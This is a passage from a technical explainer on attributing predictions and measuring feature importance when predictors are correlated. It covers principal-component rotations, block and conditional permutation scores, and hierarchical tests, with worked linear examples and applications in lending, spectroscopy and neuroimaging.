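Σ over all j of [ (entry j, l of M)² × (score of coordinate j) ]

In the running example, M has 0.81 on its diagonal and 0.59 off it. The output of the model 2x1 has a variance of 4, of which x1 receives 2.2 and x2 receives 1.8. Sharing the variance of u and w by squared loadings would have given 2 and 2. The data don't determine either division, because any rotation of independent standard normal coordinates gives another equally valid set. Du and colleagues therefore present their scores as attributions under a chosen geometry, not as a measure of what each predictor adds beyond the others. One intended use is genomics, where genes in the same pathway rise and fall together and a biologist may want to credit all the genes that carry a signal.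 The scores would mislead an analyst who wants to know whether a lender's model uses a particular column, since x2 receives 1.8 here even though the model doesn't use it.

Brenning offers a variant that keeps one original predictor and removes its linear influence from the others. If the analyst keeps x1, the second coordinate becomes x2 − 0.95·x1. Moving x1 from −1 to 2 with the second coordinate fixed then raises x2 by 2.85. For the model 2x2, x1 gets 5.7 and the second coordinate gets −0.7, even though the model does not use x1. If the analyst keeps x2 instead, x2 gets the full 5. The method suits a predictor that represents a whole group, such as June greenness for a season of satellite images, but the score describes the group rather than that predictor alone.

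### Where the rotation fails

Principal components are uncorrelated, which implies independence for jointly normal data but not in general. Suppose x1 is standard normal and x2 is x1² plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The correlation between them is zero, so the components are simply x2 and x1, and the dependence remains. With an explained case of (2, 4) and a reference point of (0, 0), the hybrids are (2, 0) and (0, 4). Real cases have x2 close to x1², so both hybrids are about 40 noise standard deviations off. The Mahalanobis check still accepts them, because their squared distances of about 4.5 are below the cutoff of 7.4, and it rejects the real case (2, 4), which has a squared distance of 8.5.

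In physical systems, principal components can be uncorrelated but still depend on each other. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) tests explanation methods on the Lorenz-63 system, three equations for x, y and z that are a standard model of chaos in weather research. The equations stay the same if x and y both change sign, so in the long run z is uncorrelated with x and with y, and PCA would leave z as its own component. But the system's states lie close to a thin butterfly-shaped surface, and an input that combines z from one state with x and y from another will usually miss it. A nonlinear transformation might follow such a surface, but the analyst would have to check it as carefully as the model.

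Yes/no predictors cause problems even when the relationship is simple. Suppose there are two such predictors, the explained case is (1, 0) and the reference point is (0, 0). If we use the sum and difference as before, the hybrids map back to (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). A tree that cuts at 0.5 will treat 0.5 as a yes or a no depending on how the software handles ties, and no customer has a value of −0.5. Counts of late payments have the same problem, since a hybrid may have 1.3 late payments.

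Dropping the small components leaves part of the prediction unexplained. An analyst who keeps only u in the worked case replaces (2, 1.5) with (1.75, 1.75), where the model 3x1 − x2 outputs 3.5 instead of 4.5. The explanation then accounts for 5.5 of the 6.5 units, so 15% is missing, although u has 97.5% of the predictors' variance. For the model 10·(x1 − x2), the whole amount would be missing. The percentage of variance that PCA software reports describes only the predictors, so the analyst should list the unexplained remainder on its own line in the explanation.

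Components can also change from one sample to the next. For normal data and unstandardised predictors, the standard error of a component's direction is about

√(λ1·λ2) / [ (λ1 − λ2)·√n ] radians

where λ1 and λ2 are the variances of the two components and n is the number of rows. With 1,000 rows this is about 0.3 degrees at a correlation of 0.95, but 18 degrees at a correlation of 0.05, where the variances are 1.05 and 0.95. Strong correlation does not always prevent it. Three predictors with pairwise correlations of 0.9 have components with variances of 2.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The leading one is stable, but the data give no reason to prefer any particular pair of directions for the other two, and a refit would produce new ones. The analyst can get around this by changing the two tied components together, since every choice of directions covers the same plane.

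### Loadings that people can read

Even if a component is stable and its hybrid is plausible, it is of little use if nobody can say what it represents. *Common Steps in Machine Learning Might Hinder The Explainability Aims in Medicine* (2024) argues that clinicians can't interpret the coefficients of components because components have no units. It also argues that each original predictor's contribution is hard to reassemble because it is spread over several components.

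Brenning's rock glacier data are a favourable case for principal components. They describe 1,000 locations in the Andes of central Chile, half of them on rock glaciers, with 46 predictors. Forty of these measure texture in satellite images, and the typical texture predictor has a correlation of 0.92 with the one it is most strongly correlated with. The first principal component of the 40 is close to their average and measures how striped the surface looks. Another component contrasts wide stripes with narrow ones. The first two components explain 72% of the variance in the texture predictors.

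Brenning computed principal components for the texture predictors alone and left the terrain predictors as they were, because the two groups are only weakly correlated. Shuffling the texture predictors one at a time made each look unimportant, but the two leading texture components ranked near the top, behind slope angle. The components thus recovered, much as a block score would, an effect that single-predictor shuffling had missed because the texture predictors nearly duplicate one another. They also showed the effect's direction, with more striped texture raising the predicted probability of a rock glacier.

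In finance, yields on government bonds of different maturities move together, and their first principal component is close to a parallel shift of all of them. The next two correspond roughly to changes in the slope and curvature of the yield curve.

### Components that take the outcome into account

PCA uses only the predictors, so a component can have a large variance but be unrelated to the outcome. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (Au, Herbinger and colleagues, 2021) uses a supervised version that finds the weighted sum of predictors that depends most strongly on the outcome, measured by the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, with a penalty that sets many loadings to zero. Some tests of a block's importance over a whole dataset also use learned summaries of this kind.

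The plot has one point for each case. For case i, the analyst gives every row in the dataset case i's values for the whole group, runs the model and averages the outputs. The point's height is this average, and its horizontal position is the case's value on the supervised component. The analyst never runs the model on values mapped back from the component, because every group of values comes from a real row. The component only sets the points' horizontal positions, so binary predictors cause no difficulty. The drawback is that the plot shows a cloud of points where a conventional plot would show a curve.

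Au and colleagues tested this on 500 simulated rows with 50 predictors, the first ten highly correlated and the last ten almost uncorrelated. The outcome was noise plus the factor

Z = x5 − 2·x8 − 4·x25 + 8·x47 + 4·x49

Au and colleagues fitted a random forest to each of 100 such datasets. The supervised component matched Z with a mean squared error of 0.7, compared with 1.9 for an unsupervised component with the same kind of penalty. They also tried totalvis, which Seedorff and Brown proposed in 2021. It moves along an ordinary principal component and maps back to the original predictors, as in the worked case above. In almost half of the datasets, its curve for the leading component sloped downwards, which Au and colleagues call misleading because the outcome rises with Z.

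The result is weaker evidence against mapping back than it seems. In this simulation all 50 predictors follow a shared variable, with a strength of 0.84 for the first ten, 0.52 for x25 and 0.2 for the last ten. When the shared variable rises by 1, Z changes on average by 0.84·(1 − 2) − 0.52·4 + 0.2·(8 + 4) = −0.52. The leading component follows the shared variable, so a nearly flat or slightly falling curve is roughly correct for it. The component does not recover Z, whose heaviest weights are on the least correlated predictors. A component's sign is also arbitrary, since reversing all its loadings gives an equally valid component. This may explain why the totalvis curve also sloped downwards in most datasets of a second simulation, in which the shared movement should raise the outcome.

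The supervised component favours directions related to the outcome, so an analyst who uses it to audit a model may miss a direction that the model relies on without good reason. Choosing the component by its relation to the model's predictions would be better for an audit.

Au and colleagues also applied the plot to a random forest that predicted people's self-rated conscientiousness from 1,821 measures of their smartphone behaviour. The component for the group of app-usage measures was interpretable: people who used weather apps more had higher predicted conscientiousness. The effects in these data are very small, so this is more a hypothesis than a finding.

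### Spectra

Spectra are well suited to using one principal component per block. A spectrum records intensity at hundreds of neighbouring energies or wavelengths, and nearby channels are highly correlated because they belong to the same peak. If the height of a peak varies between samples, the leading component of that stretch of the spectrum has the shape of the peak.

Ribeiro, Melquiades and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Model eXplainer*, built a method on this idea, called SMX. An expert divides the spectrum into zones, for example around the emission line of iron, and the leading component gives each sample one score per zone. Cutting the scores at their 20th, 40th, 60th and 80th percentiles produces rules such as "iron score above 1.23". For the samples that satisfy a rule, the method replaces every channel in the zone by its median and measures how much the model's output changes.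 So it tests the zone as a whole block, and the component serves only to select samples and express the rule. A threshold τ maps back to a spectrum:

threshold spectrum = average of the zone + τ × loadings

A chemist can lay this curve over a measured sample and see on which side it falls.

SMX then multiplies each zone's effect by the share of variance that its leading component explains. This lowers the rank of a zone that its leading component summarizes poorly, even if the model relies heavily on that zone. For instance, a zone containing two overlapping peaks could drop in rank for reasons unrelated to the model.

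Ribeiro and colleagues compared SMX with SHAP, permutation importance and a measure specific to partial least squares, a linear method. They used three types of classifier and eight real datasets of X-ray and gamma-ray spectra from samples such as soil, milk and bank notes. To test whether a ranking reflected the model, they masked the zones in order of importance and recorded how much the predictions changed. They found no significant difference in six of seven comparisons, but SHAP's ranking did significantly better than SMX's for neural networks. With only eight datasets, the lack of significant differences is weak evidence that the methods perform equally well. Two of the eight neural networks also predicted no better than always naming the more common class, so explaining their predictions has little value.

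SMX did better than SHAP at ranking zones that experts had marked as chemically plausible, for two of the three classifiers. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that this partly reflects how well the experts drew the zones in advance. Higgs and colleagues object more generally that an explanation may match what a scientist expects and still misrepresent the model. Their neural network predicted Lorenz-63 almost perfectly, explaining 99.99% of the variance, yet its attributions could differ most from those derived from the equations where its forecasts were best. An accurate model and a plausible explanation are therefore not enough to validate a set of components for weather or climate fields, where attributions can rarely be checked against known equations.

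### Choosing between components and blocks

Blocks require fewer assumptions about the data than principal components, because changing a whole block works equally well for curved relationships, yes/no variables and counts. They are the safer default for explaining decisions to the people affected.

Principal components are worth the extra work when the predictors are continuous, their joint distribution is roughly elliptical, and the difference between the predictors is meaningful. They are also useful for checking a model, because a large score for a small-variance component shows that the model relies on a contrast that varies little in the data, which a joint block score can hide.

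An analyst can combine blocks and principal components by grouping dependent predictors into blocks, computing components within each block, and using these instead of the original predictors as the block's members in an Owen calculation. The calculation then divides each block's total among uncorrelated components. In the worked case, the block's total of 6.5 splits into 5.5 for the common level and 1.0 for the gap.

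The balance block of the second declined applicant illustrates how this could work in lending. Her standardised card balance is 0.53 above the reference point and her total debt is 1.97 above it. The sum component would cover how much more she owes overall, and the difference component would cover how much of the debt is not on cards. If the correlation between the two predictors were 0.9, the gap between her two values would be about three standard deviations from the average, and a hybrid that keeps this gap would be equally unusual in that respect. A lender could not give "second principal component of balances" as a specific reason for refusing her, but "amount of debt other than card balances" might be acceptable.

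## Measuring the importance of blocks across a dataset

A lender may want to know how much a model relies on a block of predictors across all its customers, for example when deciding whether to keep paying for that data. Analysts usually measure this by removing the block's information and seeing how much the model's error rises. They can remove it in several ways, and the resulting scores can differ by a factor of 80 even with two predictors.

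### Five scores for one pair

Suppose that x1 and x2 are standard normal with a correlation of 0.95, as before. The outcome is y = x1 + x2 plus noise, and the fitted model is exactly x1 + x2.

| What the analyst does | Rise in mean squared error | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffles x1 | 2 | How much worse would this model predict if its x1 values were unrelated to everything else? |
| Shuffles x1 conditionally on x2 | 0.195 | How much does this model rely on what x1 adds to x2? |
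| Removes x1 and refits | 0.0975 | How much accuracy would a new model lose without x1? |
| Shuffles x1 and x2 together | 7.8 | How much worse would this model predict if it knew nothing about the pair? |
| Removes both and refits | 3.9 | How much accuracy would a new model lose without the pair? |

Shuffling x1 alone raises the error by twice the variance of its term, as for any additive model, and that variance is 1.

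Shuffling both predictors together replaces the sum x1 + x2 with the sum from another row. The variance of the sum is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.95 = 3.9, and the error rises by twice that, 7.8. This is nearly twice the total increase from shuffling them separately, because x1 and x2 are usually high or low together, so the errors from losing them tend to have the same sign.

Conditional permutation replaces x1 with another value that would be plausible for the same x2. At a correlation of 0.95, x1 has a variance of 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975 among cases with the same x2, so the mean squared difference between two such values is 0.195. For a coefficient b and a correlation ρ, the score is 2b²(1 − ρ²). With b fixed at 1, the score falls from 2 at a correlation of zero to 0.72 at 0.8 and 0.04 at 0.99, because x1 varies less around the value x2 predicts as the correlation rises.

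Refitting without x1 gives half the conditional permutation score. The refitted model, 1.95·x2, uses x2 to predict x1 and loses only the 0.0975 of x1's variance that x2 can't predict. Conditional permutation replaces x1 with a random plausible value given x2, which varies around the best guess as much as the true value does, so the loss doubles. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, use this factor of two to correct a theorem of Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, which stated that the two scores are equal. They also show that averaging the model's predictions over k plausible replacements gives 1 + 1/k times the refitting score, which is 0.107 here with ten replacements. Du and colleagues include the factor of one half in their definition of conditional importance, so published scores may differ by a factor of two for this reason alone.

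The joint score also lets us answer a question that the single scores cannot. Earlier sections used four linear models that predict real cases almost equally well. If the true relationship is x1 + x2, these models have the following scores.

| Fitted model | Shuffle x1 | Shuffle x2 | Shuffle x1 conditionally | Shuffle x2 conditionally | Shuffle both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | 2 | 2 | 0.195 | 0.195 | 7.8 |
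| 2x1 | 7.8 | 0 | 0.39 | 0 | 7.8 |
| 2x2 | 0 | 7.8 | 0 | 0.39 | 7.8 |
| 3x1 − x2 | 17.4 | 1.8 | 0.585 | −0.195 | 7.8 |

The pair gets 7.8 in every row, but the single scores depend on which of the four models the training happened to produce. Conditional permutation makes the differences smaller, but it still ranks x1 and x2 in opposite orders for the models 2x1 and 2x2. The score in the last row is negative because that model has the wrong sign for x2, so scrambling the part of x2 that x1 can't predict slightly improves its predictions.

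### Shuffling, replacing or removing a whole block

To shuffle a block jointly, the analyst replaces the block's values in each row with those from one other row. The values within the block still fit together, but they may not fit the rest of the row. This is not a problem if the blocks are independent, but if they are correlated, joint shuffling can create unrealistic rows, just as shuffling single predictors can.

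Conditional permutation of a block avoids this in four steps:

1. Predict every member of the block from the predictors outside it.
2. Subtract the predictions from the actual values to get the residuals.
3. Shuffle the residuals across rows, keeping the residuals of one row together.
4. Add the shuffled residuals to the predictions.

The block keeps only the information that can be predicted from the other predictors. The procedure assumes that the residuals are equally spread for all cases, which is true of normally distributed data. This would not hold if, say, card balances varied much more among customers with high incomes. A customer with a low income could then receive a large negative residual and end up with a negative balance.

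Refitting needs no such assumption and never runs a model on a hybrid. *xplainfi* (2026), an R package for these methods, calls it leave-one-group-out. This method requires a new model for every block, which takes a long time if the model is slow to train. *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance* (2026) describes how to avoid this by training many small models, each on a random selection of blocks, and later picking out those trained without the block of interest. The blocks may overlap.

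A refitted model also differs from the original for reasons unrelated to the missing block, such as different random choices in training, and these differences don't cancel. Reyero Lobo and colleagues show that, in a linear model with normally distributed predictors, the average refitting score of a predictor that adds nothing to the others shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of training rows n grows, while its conditional score shrinks in proportion to 1/n². They also prove that the conditional score goes to zero if either the fitted model ignores the predictor or the replacement values are accurate, whereas refitting requires both the original and refitted models to be good.

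One can also measure how well a block predicts without the others. The leave-in version in *xplainfi* trains a model on one block and compares it with a model that has no predictors. *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (2026) removes a whole correlated group, then adds back one member and measures how much accuracy returns. In the running example, adding back either x1 or x2 recovers 3.80 of the 3.9 lost by removing both. A high score means that a predictor can stand in for its block, but the outcome may not depend on that predictor. If y were x1 plus noise, x2 would still recover 90% as much as x1.

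### False positives among correlated blocks

Besides scoring a block's importance, scientists often want to test whether it contains any information about the outcome that the other predictors lack. Such tests usually allow a false-positive rate of 5%, meaning that they wrongly flag 5% of the blocks that add nothing. When predictors are correlated, plain shuffling can far exceed this rate. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (Chamma, Engemann and Thirion, 2023) explains why for linear models.

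Suppose that y is x1 plus noise with a variance of 1, so x2 adds nothing, and that the fitted model is 0.9·x1 + 0.1·x2. Coefficient errors of this size are typical with about 1,000 training rows at a correlation of 0.95. On real rows the two errors nearly cancel, because x2 is close to x1, and they add only 0.001 to the mean squared error. Shuffling x2 breaks the cancellation and raises the added error to 0.02, so x2 gets a score of 0.019. More test rows don't remove this score, because the fitted coefficients stay the same, but they make it easier to detect. With one shuffle, about 600 test rows give x2 an even chance of appearing significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level. Conditional permutation gives x2 a score of exactly zero, because the replacement values follow x1 as closely as the real ones.

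Extrapolation does not affect the result in this example, because a linear model behaves the same way everywhere. An analyst whose model extrapolates well can therefore still get false positives from plain shuffling.

Chamma, Thirion and Engemann (2023), in *Variable Importance in High-Dimensional Settings Requires Grouping*, extended the conditional method to blocks and tested it in a simulation. They generated 1,000 rows of 50 normal predictors in ten blocks of five. The correlation was 0.8 within blocks and 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 between blocks. The outcome was a linear function of one predictor from each of the first five blocks, plus noise, so the other five blocks were irrelevant. They repeated each setting 100 times.

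With a neural network as the model, conditional permutation of blocks kept the false-positive rate at the target of 5% in every setting. Joint shuffling failed to do so when the blocks were highly correlated with one another. Keeping each block whole was not enough, because at a between-block correlation of 0.8 a shuffled block fits the rest of its row no better than a single shuffled predictor would. In this setting, a row with one shuffled block has an average squared Mahalanobis distance of about 86, compared with 50 for real rows and an outlier cutoff of 71.

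The choice of model also mattered. Conditional permutation with a random forest did better than plain joint shuffling with the network, but it didn't fully reach the target under strong correlation. The forests explained about 80% of the variance in the outcome, and the networks about 95%. The results were similar when Chamma and colleagues added products of predictors to the outcome.

Plain joint shuffling was nevertheless among the best methods at ranking relevant blocks above irrelevant ones, along with conditional permutation and refitting. Its fault lies in the test, so an analyst who only wanted to rank the blocks would have lost little by using it in this simulation. The leave-in method and a method that shuffles everything except the block both ranked worse as the correlation between blocks rose, because an irrelevant block can then predict the outcome through its correlation with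 relevant ones. The AUC of a grouped Shapley method for whole datasets, here the chance that it ranked a relevant block above an irrelevant one, also fell from about 0.95 at low correlations to 0.76 at high ones.

The conditional test divides a block's average score by its standard deviation and treats the ratio as a standard normal variable. Reyero Lobo and colleagues object that the ratio need not be normal when a block adds nothing and the model doesn't use it, because replacing the block's values then changes nothing, and both the score and its standard deviation shrink towards zero. They propose either adding a small correction to the standard deviation or comparing each row's loss before and after with a Wilcoxon test, which uses ranks and doesn't assume normality. On breast tumour data with an artificial irrelevant predictor, the Wilcoxon version detected real predictors and controlled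 false positives, whereas the tests with the corrected standard deviation detected nothing. The problem doesn't seem serious in practice, since the p-values in the simulation above were slightly too large, but the Wilcoxon test is the safer choice.

### Predicting age from sixteen blocks

Chamma and colleagues also applied the block method to 8,357 volunteers from the UK Biobank, a large health study, and predicted their ages from brain scans and questionnaires. They took their 16 blocks from an earlier study. The largest had 1,485 measures of how activity in different brain regions varies together. Nine blocks had 48 measures each from diffusion scans, which track the movement of water in tissue, and the education block had two measures.

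Blocks of this size are slow to process because each one requires a model that predicts all its members from the predictors outside the block. To reduce this work, the network's first layer compressed each block into a few weighted sums, and the conditional permutation was applied to those sums. The weights are like the loadings of principal components, except that they are trained to predict the outcome. In a simulation with 1,000 predictors in ten blocks, the compression roughly halved the computing time, and the relevant blocks were detected about as well as without it.

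At p < 0.001, all the brain blocks were significant except mean diffusivity, one of the nine diffusion blocks. Lifestyle and education were also among the top blocks, although the test measures only the information they add to the brain scans. A model refitted without the non-significant blocks explained about 80% of the variance in age and was off by 2.9 years on average, which was not visibly worse than the full model.

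Mean diffusivity is the average of the diffusion rates along three directions, which are also blocks in the model. Those rates determine it exactly, so its conditional importance should be zero even if it changes strongly with age. But the same argument applies to each of the three rates, since any one of the four measures can be calculated from the others. The three rates probably passed the test because the compressed sums no longer satisfy this identity. Their significance is therefore weak evidence that each carries information of its own, and an analyst who wanted a firm answer would put all four measures in one block.

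The results also depend on how the predictors are grouped. Chamma and colleagues warn that predefined blocks can lead to poor inference if important predictors are spread across all of them.

In the earlier paper on single predictors, Chamma and colleagues used the same volunteers. For age, the conditional method rejected 16 of the 66 brain measures that plain shuffling flagged. Nobody knows which of the 16 are irrelevant. Some may be false positives of plain shuffling, and some may be useful measures whose neighbours carry the same information.

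### Testing down a cluster tree

A block test requires the analyst to choose the blocks before testing. Paillard, Collas and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Variable Importance with Statistical Control for Medical Data-Based Prediction*, avoid this by testing every block in a cluster tree, from the full set of predictors down to individual ones. A tree of p predictors has 2p − 1 nodes, so 100 predictors require 199 scores.

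They divide the data into several parts, usually ten, and train the model once for each part with that part held out. For each node, they calculate the conditional permutation score on each held-out part and use a t-test to check whether the average is above zero. They then replace each node's p-value with the largest among its own and those of all the blocks that contain it, so a predictor can be significant only if every block containing it is too. Finally, they multiply the p-values by p. This is meant to limit the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false discovery, for any set of non-overlapping nodes.

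The proof relies on the work of Chamma and colleagues for the validity of each single test, so it has the gap that Reyero Lobo and colleagues point out. In simulations by Paillard and colleagues, however, the tree method controlled the family-wise error rate even when correlations were very high or the outcome was very noisy. They generated 400 rows of 124 predictors in five blocks of 4 to 64 members, with linear and nonlinear outcomes, and repeated each setting 100 times. The tree method separated relevant from irrelevant predictors as well as single-predictor conditional permutation did, and its computing time was of the same order.

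The method was then applied to brain scans of 1,616 people from a study of Alzheimer's disease. The predictors were the densities of grey matter in 116 brain regions, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.94. A linear classifier had an AUC of 0.93 for telling patients with Alzheimer's disease from healthy controls and 0.78 for telling them from patients with mild cognitive impairment. For the second task, the method identified the hippocampi, part of the orbitofrontal cortex, the putamen and the thalamus, all of which earlier work had linked to the disease. It also found the left and right caudate significant as a pair, although neither was significant alone. Their correlation is 0.84, so either can largely replace the other as a predictor.

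#### Sharing a block's importance among its branches

The shrinkage described above also occurs when moving down the tree. In the running example the pair scores 7.8 and its members score 0.195 each, so 7.41 units are lost at the last split. Paillard and colleagues add an optional step that passes this remainder to the children. A child counts as strong if its average score is large enough relative to its variation across the held-out parts. If both children are strong, each receives half of the remainder, which would bring x1 and x2 to 3.9 each.

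The paper's text and formula differ when only one child is strong. In the text, the weak child keeps its own score, to avoid false positives, but in the formula it receives the whole remainder. For the model 2x1, the formula would assign 0.39 to x1 and 7.41 to x2, which the model doesn't use. The formula probably contains a misprint, so anyone who implements the method should follow the text or check the published code.

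The sharing step made a large difference on recordings of electrical brain activity from 1,234 healthy people, who opened and closed their eyes. A logistic regression predicted whether their eyes were closed from 442 predictors, the signal strength at 26 electrodes in 17 frequency bands. Every pair of predictors had a correlation above 0.9. Without sharing, the tree method found nothing significant, but with sharing it selected 55 predictors, mostly around 10 Hz at the back of the head. This matches the Berger effect, a well-known rise in that rhythm when people close their eyes.

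A model with only the 55 selected predictors recovered 96% of the full model's performance, but with correlations above 0.9, a random selection of 55 might have come close too. The location of the selected predictors is better evidence. However, Paillard and colleagues have not proved that the sharing step limits false positives. They only conjecture that such a guarantee holds outside a neighbourhood of the truly relevant predictors, so findings that appear only after sharing are best treated as candidates for another study.

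### Scoring single predictors inside the envelope

Residual permutation is the obvious choice for analysts who need a score for each predictor and want to avoid hybrids, but it can still produce impossible values. Borgonovo and colleagues give the example of two predictors that lie between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.95. If x2 is 0.98, the prediction for x1 is also close to 1, and adding a positive residual from another row can push x1 above 1.

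To fix this, they convert each predictor to a normal scale by its rank, shuffle the residuals on that scale, and convert back, which keeps the new values within the range of the data. They prove that the new rows follow the same distribution as the real ones if the converted predictors are jointly normal, which the copula method for conditional Shapley values also assumes. A variant replaces the residual shuffle with knockoffs, artificial copies of the predictors that have the same correlations with each other as the originals.

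In the earlier ten-predictor test, with a correlation of 0.9 between x1 and x2, both methods came close to the correct conditional scores for linear models and neural networks but were less consistent for random forests. The reference values look slightly off, since those for the eight other predictors are about 5% higher than in the uncorrelated setting, though nothing about these predictors has changed. The error is small compared with the fivefold fall in the correct score of x1.

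For the linear regression with 78 product terms on the Boston Housing data, the most important predictor under plain shuffling was ZN, the share of land zoned for large plots, with a score of about 220. The rank-based residual shuffle lowered its score to 0.72, and the tax rate and access to highways ranked first, as they did for the neural network. The knockoff version lowered the score of ZN only to 54, so it seems to have left some extrapolation in place.

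These scores still shrink as correlation increases, which Zhu and Apley consider as serious a problem as extrapolation. Suppose the model is x1 + x2 + 0.32·x3, where x3 is independent of the other two. When x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.95, x3 has a higher conditional score than x1, although x1's coefficient is about three times as large. This ranking is right for someone deciding which single measurement to stop collecting, but misleading for someone who wants to know how strongly the model responds to each input.

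Zhu and Apley's own method addresses the second question. It builds on accumulated local effects, which break a large change in a predictor into small steps. For each step in a predictor x1, the analyst takes only the rows whose value of x1 lies in a narrow interval, moves x1 from one edge of the interval to the other, and records the change in output. The inputs therefore stay close to real rows. Zhu and Apley add up these changes along paths through the data and use the variance of the result as the score. If a predictor's effect adds to the rest of the model, its score is the variance of its own term, whatever the correlations. They report rankings similar to those of plain shuffling when the model extrapolates well, and more reliable ones when it doesn't, with a fraction of the computation.

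Borgonovo and colleagues tried two scores based on the same steps. The first averages the squared changes, and both its values and its ranking were far from the correct conditional ones. They attribute this to remaining extrapolation, but the score's definition is enough to explain the wrong values. For the model x1 + x2, a step of width h changes the output by h, so the score is h²/2 and depends on the interval the analyst chooses. The second score averages the squared slope, which removes this dependence, and it gave x1 and x2 the same importance as the three uncorrelated predictors with the same coefficient.

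Small steps avoid regions without data but don't resolve the ambiguity between equally good models. The variance of the x1 term is 1 in the model x1 + x2, 4 in 2x1, 0 in 2x2 and 9 in 3x1 − x2.

### Adding up contributions in additive models

If a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each predictor, the analyst can read each predictor's contribution off its function at real rows, without hybrids. For such models, Bosschieter and colleagues define a block's score as the average absolute value of its members' combined contribution. The score measures how far the block typically moves a prediction. It is calculated without outcomes, so it doesn't measure accuracy.

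For the model x1 + x2, each predictor alone scores 0.80 and the pair scores 1.58. For x1 − x2, each still scores 0.80 but the pair scores only 0.25, because the contributions cancel in most rows. The block's score cannot exceed the sum of its members' scores, and a large gap is a sign of cancellation.

The method needs no refitting or shuffling, and it was about ten times as fast as joint shuffling on a range of public datasets. The analyst can also define new blocks after training, and the blocks may overlap.

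Bosschieter and colleagues used it to study depressive symptoms in 521 adolescents across 1,396 visits. The model predicted high levels of fear, anxiety and sadness from 154 predictors in nine blocks, with an AUC of 0.87. Emotional stability was the most important single predictor, but five of the nine blocks scored higher. Only five of the 20 most important predictors came from the top block, life events and trauma. This block contains twelve closely related measures of stressful and positive events, and the model divides their shared effect among them.

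They then trained new models on only the highest-scoring blocks. With three blocks, the model predicted almost as well as with all nine, even though the other six had substantial scores. Those six blocks affect the full model's predictions, but most of the information they provide is also in the first three. The block scores would have misled someone choosing which questionnaires to drop, and that person would have needed the refitted models.

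The same caution applies to the second case, in which a model predicts death within 90 days of a hip replacement for 105,336 patients in Pennsylvania. A block of measures describing the patient's neighbourhood, such as income, education and internet access, scored about eight times as high as race and higher than age and sex combined. This compares a block of many predictors with single predictors. Race is also correlated with where people live, and this type of model splits a shared effect between correlated predictors, so race would probably score higher if the neighbourhood measures were left out. Only roughly 300 patients (about 0.3%) died, which leaves little data for separating the effects of race and neighbourhood.
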